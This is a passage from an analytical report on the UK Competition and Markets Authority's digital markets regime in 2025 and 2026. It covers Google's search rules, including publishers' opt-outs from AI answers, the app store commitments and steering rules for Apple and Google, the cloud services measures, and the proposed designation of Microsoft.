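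In *CMA completes its initial designations in mobile ecosystems and search*, the law firm Steptoe interpreted the political message more bluntly, as meaning that the government wanted the CMA to stop singling out American technology companies and concentrate on specifically British problems. That would be awkward for Hayter's unit because the turnover thresholds rule out most British digital companies.

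### The roadmaps and the mobile designations

On 10 March, in *Promoting competition and protecting consumers in the digital age*, Cardell (2025) added a step that the DMCC Act does not require. With each proposed designation, the CMA would publish a roadmap showing which problems it would deal with first, which could wait and which it was still considering. Companies would know what to expect, and the CMA would not have to take on everything at once.

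In its search roadmap of June 2025, the CMA put four measures first. Google might have to offer people a choice of search services, possibly including AI assistants, and rank results fairly. It might also have to give publishers more control over how it used their content, including in AI answers, and let people take their search data to other services. The CMA left three other issues until 2026 at the earliest: Google's bargaining position with publishers over the terms for using their content, its treatment of specialised search firms, and the transparency of its advertising.

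The mobile roadmaps followed on 23 July. Between 90% and 100% of UK mobile devices run on Apple's or Google's platform, and the CMA had heard complaints about unpredictable app reviews, app store search rankings that might favour the owners' apps, and commissions of up to 30% on some purchases. It proposed to look early at app review and ranking, and at letting developers steer customers to other ways to pay. It also planned to give developers better access to the iPhone's functions, including those needed for digital wallets. These interoperability measures were specific to Apple, unlike the broad EU rule that Hayter had ruled out in January.

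The CMA (2025) designated both companies on 22 October, the last day allowed, after hearing from more than 150 interested parties. It found that people rarely switch between Apple and Android devices, so a business that wants to reach everyone has to go through both companies. It did not expect AI to remove either firm's market power within five years. The CMA had not yet imposed any remedies, and Hayter said only that the platforms' rules "may be limiting innovation and competition".

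By then the timetable that he and Cardell had given the Lords had slipped, as the third investigation did not start in mid-2025. The CMA said in June that it would concentrate on the existing cases for the rest of the year and that its board would consider another investigation in early 2026. Workload and the government's steer are both plausible explanations for the delay, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

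The first conduct requirements were also late. In January, Hayter had defended the nine-month investigations partly by saying that the CMA would work on conduct requirements at the same time, and Cardell had hoped to introduce some immediately on designation. By June, the CMA planned to consult on them shortly after designation, and in October it expected to start consulting later that year. It opened its first consultation on rules for Google search on 28 January 2026.

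## Rules, commitments and criticism in 2026

Hayter, who was still in post in December 2026, gave his own account of the regime's progress in *On track* (2026), a speech in London on 7 September. The event marked a report by the think tank IPPR that called for bolder enforcement. The hosts were the Financial Times, the campaign group Reset and the News Media Association, which represents news publishers. Hayter compared the CMA with the British runner Josh Kerr, who had announced months in advance which record he would break and on what date, and then broke it. He said the CMA was likewise "doing exactly what we said we would do".

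The CMA kept to the content of its plans more closely than to the dates. Its measures on search and mobile followed the roadmaps of summer 2025. But the third investigation, already late, did not open until May 2026, and the first rule came nearly eight months after Google's designation. The law firm Macfarlanes wrote of "considerable delay" in *The CMA’s SMS investigations into Apple and Google*.

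| Subject | Form | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' content in Google search | Conduct requirement | Final decision 3 June 2026; compliance deadline 3 December |
| Fair ranking in Google search | Conduct requirement | Final decision 17 June; six months to implement |
| Portability of Google search data | Conduct requirement | Final decision 17 June; three months to implement |
| Choice of search service | Draft conduct requirement | Consultation from 28 January |
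| App review, app ranking, data use and access to Apple's functions | Commitments | In force from 1 April |
| Steering users to payment outside the app stores | Draft conduct requirements | Consultation from 30 June |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | Voluntary process | Announced 31 March; progress update 16 October |
| Microsoft's business software | SMS investigation | Opened 14 May; decision due by 13 February 2027 |

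### The rules for Google search

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over how it uses their search content in generative AI, and to explain that use in plain terms. It deals with the complaint about the link between search indexing and AI that Hayter had relayed to the Lords in January 2025.

One control covers "grounding", in which an AI system looks up web pages and bases its answer on them. Publishers must be able to refuse this for a whole directory of their site or for a single page. A newspaper could, for example, withhold its investigations but leave its recipes available. Google may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary search results for refusing, according to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. After the consultation,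 the CMA added a right to opt out of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*.

Google had until 3 December to comply, with three more months to build the page-level control. In February, its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) had objected that some of the CMA's drafts would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences" for users, publishers and Google's ability to invest in the UK. A month later, Google announced that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that the CMA concluded from this that the publisher rule was unlikely to be very onerous. That is a fair inference, but the CMA had already published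 the draft rule by then, so Google may have been preparing for an obligation it expected.

Hayter said the aim was to give publishers "a fairer negotiation with Google". A publisher that can keep its work out of AI answers and still appear in search has some bargaining power. But the rule does not set a price, and if a small publisher withholds its work, Google may use someone else's instead. The CMA's roadmap had deferred the terms on which Google uses publishers' content, and Hayter did not list them among the next measures.

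The other two requirements came a fortnight later. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) obliges it to provide free tools that let people in the UK pass their search history and other search data to a company of their choice. When Hayter spoke, Google still had time left to implement all three requirements, so he had few results to report.

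The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, argued in *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) that the rules did not address the underlying causes of Google's power. The consumer group Which? (2026) wanted Google to share more of its data and the CMA to examine Google's distribution agreements, and worried that the CMA was holding back where other countries were taking similar action. The CMA's own 2020 study supports these critics on distribution. It found that Google's payments for default status helped to keep competitors out, and none of the three rules covers those payments. The CMA said in June that it would keep the requirements under review and might add to them.

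The draft rule that deals most directly with defaults concerns choice screens, which ask people to pick a search service instead of keeping the one already set. In January the CMA proposed to make them a legal requirement on Android phones and to introduce them in Google's Chrome browser. Respondents disagreed about whether the screens should include AI assistants. Supporters said that people increasingly use assistants to look for information, while opponents said that assistants do not deliver what people expect from a search engine.

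Hayter described both positions in September without choosing between them. Listing assistants on the screen would treat them as alternatives to search, even though the CMA left Gemini, Google's own assistant, out of the search designation. A screen without them would leave out some of Google's newest competitors.

### Commitments from Apple and Google

Hayter argued that the CMA should be flexible and use whichever tool gets results soonest, whether a binding rule or an agreement. His main example was the commitments that Apple and Google offered in February 2026. According to Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, the companies promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps and how they use developers' data. Apple also promised a process for developers to request access to iPhone and iPad functions.

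These promises have little legal force. The law firm Kennedys pointed out in *The UK digital markets regime in action* that they sit outside the mechanisms for commitments that the DMCC Act expressly provides. If Apple breaks one, the CMA can start work on a conduct requirement, which it could enforce with fines once the requirement was in place.

Liam Byrne called them "frankly legally meaningless" at a hearing that February. He chairs the Business and Trade Committee, which succeeded the committee that questioned Hayter in 2019. Another MP, Peter Fortune, warned that the CMA would have to restart enforcement if the companies did not comply. Open Web Advocacy's *Open letter why the CMA must enforce the DMCCA* quotes his warning. The Coalition for App Fairness, which represents app developers, told the CMA it was "extremely disappointed". It wanted binding rules on steering and alternative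 ways to distribute apps, and thought nothing else would weaken the two companies' hold on the market.

The CMA acknowledged that most respondents had opposed the commitments. It said the commitments were the "swiftest and most pragmatic" way to deal with complaints about transparency and let it use its resources to maximum effect. It would promptly consider formal requirements if they failed. In September, Hayter said commitments had suited the early months of the regime and a set of relatively well understood issues. He said later issues would probably be trickier, and his audience should not expect the CMA to choose commitments in every case. He also said commitments "are only as good as the monitoring and enforcement of them" and invited people to judge the CMA on that.

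The argument from speed is good, because the commitments took effect two months before the first conduct requirement existed. The fallback of imposing a requirement is weaker than it sounds, because the CMA would have to draft it and consult on it before punishing anyone, and a company could use that time to delay.

Hayter said the commitments were "already yielding results", giving the example that developers had begun to use Apple's new process. This shows that developers want access, but not how often Apple grants it. Better evidence was due at the end of September, when Apple was to publish its first annual report on the process and the CMA expected to receive its first compliance data from both companies.

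### The draft rules on steering

The CMA chose formal rules for steering, which means telling an app's users that they can pay elsewhere. For example, an app might link to the developer's website, where the price may be lower because the app store takes a smaller commission or none. The CMA opened consultations on draft requirements for Apple and Google on 30 June 2026. The drafts would restrict the companies' power to prevent steering, set out what users should see when they follow a link to pay elsewhere, and limit the commission on the resulting sales, according to ITIF's *Comments to UK’s Competition and Markets Authority Regarding Steering Conduct Requirements* (2026).

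The limit on commission matters most, because a right to link out is worth little if Apple or Google can charge nearly as much for the link as for a sale in the store. Hayter reported "diametrically opposed views" on how to set the fee. Apple and Google told the CMA that the fee could acceptably be based only on the value of what they provide. Many developers replied that the platforms would abuse such a vague measure, and that any fee should reflect costs.

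The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the drafts as a whole. The DMCC Act allows only proportionate requirements, which must be effective, no more onerous than necessary, and the least onerous of the equally effective options. The Chamber saw no evidence that the rules would improve on what the market already produced, since output was rising and developers could reach customers outside the stores. But rising output is weak evidence for this view, because an app market can grow quickly while developers still pay more than they would if the stores had to compete for them.

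Hayter's general answer was that the CMA intervenes only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and that being proportionate "doesn't mean being timid". He accepted that rules could impose significant costs on the designated firms. In August the CMA replaced Martin Coleman with Katie Kapernaros as one of the people deciding the Google mobile case, and by early November it had published the responses on steering (Wraight, 2026, *CMA names new subcommittee member on Google mobile case after steering consultation*).

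Hayter also defended the CMA's "participative" method and repeated his assurance that it did not make the CMA cosy with anyone. The method's record in 2026 is mixed. Consultation clearly changed the publisher rule, which gained the opt-out from fine-tuning. On the app store commitments, most respondents objected, but the CMA went ahead with the companies' offer. A regulator does not have to agree with the people it consults, but developers had reason to wonder how much difference taking part had made.

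### Cloud services

The CMA relied on voluntary action again in cloud computing, where businesses rent storage and computing power over the internet. Its investigation, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power. Customers struggled to switch providers or use several because of technical barriers and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. Microsoft's licensing terms for using its software on other clouds also limited choice, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*.

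On 31 March 2026 the CMA announced that both companies would act on egress fees and technical compatibility, and that its board would review progress after six months. The CMA did not open SMS investigations into their cloud services. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called this a surprise move that would raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its powers.

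Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Microsoft and Amazon, was the sharpest critic. Its chief executive, Mark Boost, said in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact". Hayter cited a more favourable view from Kip Meek, who had chaired the cloud investigation. Meek had told The Stack, in *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, that the approach was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". His opinion is significant because he knew the evidence and had left the CMA, but he gave it on the day of the announcement, before the plan had produced results.

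Hayter said in September that the two firms had already made concrete changes, and that an SMS investigation remained possible if progress stalled. In its update on 16 October, the CMA set out the steps the companies had taken but said they could do more, and on 19 November it began asking cloud developers for further evidence, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The questions concern Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines) and the systems that control who can log in to what, both of which can tie a customer to one provider. The CMA was still deciding what else to ask of the two companies sixteen months after its finding of market power.

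### Microsoft's business software and AI

The CMA treated Microsoft's software licensing more formally, as part of a strategic market status (SMS) investigation that opened on 14 May 2026 and covers far more than cloud. On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft, which would make it the third company with that status. The designation would cover five activities: PC operating systems, productivity software such as Word and Excel, security software, server operating systems and relational databases, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

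In his speech, Hayter gave AI as a particular reason for looking at business software. As companies build AI into workplace software, he wanted customers to be able to combine AI services from different suppliers. The CMA is worried about bundling, because a company that already has Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, in its software package has less reason to pay for another firm's assistant, even a better one. The CMA said it would assess whether other AI providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). The CMA's review of AI foundation models had raised a similar worry in 2024.

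Hayter's other reason was the risk of depending on a few foreign companies for the software that businesses and public services run on. If switching is hard, such dependence is a problem for the country's resilience as well as for prices. He thought competition could reduce that risk by giving customers more suppliers to choose from.

Microsoft rejected the proposal. It said in October that all its products, including Copilot, work with competing services and that customers choose them for what they offer at attractive prices. In its consultation response, it argued that the proposed scope was too broad and that the CMA should not treat commercial success as proof of entrenched power. The CMA can answer the second point because it attributed Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching, not just to its sales. The objection to the scope is stronger, because the five activities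 range from spreadsheets to databases and customers may find some much easier to replace than others.

In June, an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) urged the CMA to assess Microsoft's business products, including the AI built into them, as a single ecosystem. It argued that business customers use the applications, operating systems, security and AI together.

The CMA published the responses to its proposal on 2 December. Google supported designation and noted that the European Commission had imposed remedies on Microsoft over Windows Server in 2004 and Teams in 2025. Google sells competing cloud and office services and would gain from limits on Microsoft, so its support is weak evidence that the legal tests are met. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the British public sector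 about £60 million a year. At least eight respondents withheld their names. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027.

### Political backing and staff

*Bottleneck Britain*, the IPPR report by Roa Powell discussed at the September event, blamed politicians more than the CMA. Powell thought the DMCC Act was robust and proportionate but lacked support from senior ministers. She wanted a new strategic steer to make clear that rapid, bold enforcement is good for growth, and to prioritise openings for new competitors over investment by incumbents. She also asked the CMA to move faster on cloud services and AI.

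IPPR based part of its case on a survey of 417 businesses that the polling firm Opinium carried out in June and July 2026. In IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026), the think tank gave these results:

- 79% were concerned that large technology companies use their dominance to limit competition.
- More than a third had decided in the past two years not to offer a product because a major technology company dominated the market.
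- 68% said that leaving their main technology provider would be costly, disruptive or impossible.

Hayter had told the Lords that services that never reach the market could not be counted. The second figure gives a rough idea of how many firms hold back, but not of what the lost products were worth or whether they would have succeeded. IPPR designed the questions and surveyed only businesses that rely heavily on large technology platforms or digital infrastructure, so the results do not describe British business in general.

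Hayter welcomed much of the analysis and said he disagreed with some of it, without going through the points one by one. He said a new steer was a question for the government. He defended the existing steer by quoting its request that the CMA be "swift, predictable, independent and proportionate", and welcomed a statement by the government that it backed the CMA to use its tools as robustly as it thought necessary.

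Bruce Lawson, a web specialist in the audience, wondered in his blog post *CMA* (2026) whether the regulator was signalling to a new prime minister that it wanted to be "unmuzzled". Hayter's text gives little support for this, since he did not ask for more political cover and argued that the CMA had delivered under its existing steer.

MPs had been harsher about the CMA itself. At the February hearing on Doug Gurr's appointment as chair, Byrne said that its enforcement had been "quite weak", that it had blocked no mergers in the past year and had delayed action over Google's dealings with news producers. Gurr replied that companies invest where regulation is stable and predictable, and that the CMA would encourage investment only where this did not harm competition or consumers. The publisher rule in June partly addressed the complaint about news but did not settle the question of payment.

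Byrne also said that a budgeting error had forced the CMA to cut its staff by 10%. A month later, figures released under freedom of information law showed that staffing at the DMU had fallen by 16% since it gained its powers (Menon, 2026, *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk since getting powers*). In 2022 Hayter had expected the unit to triple in size. The figures may overstate the loss of capacity, because they cover only the core unit and staff elsewhere in the CMA also work on digital cases. Even so, the unit shrank just as it took on its first rules to enforce. Hayter did not mention staffing in September, but the CMA defended the app store commitments as making the most of its resources, which suggests that a shortage of staff may have influenced its choice of tools.
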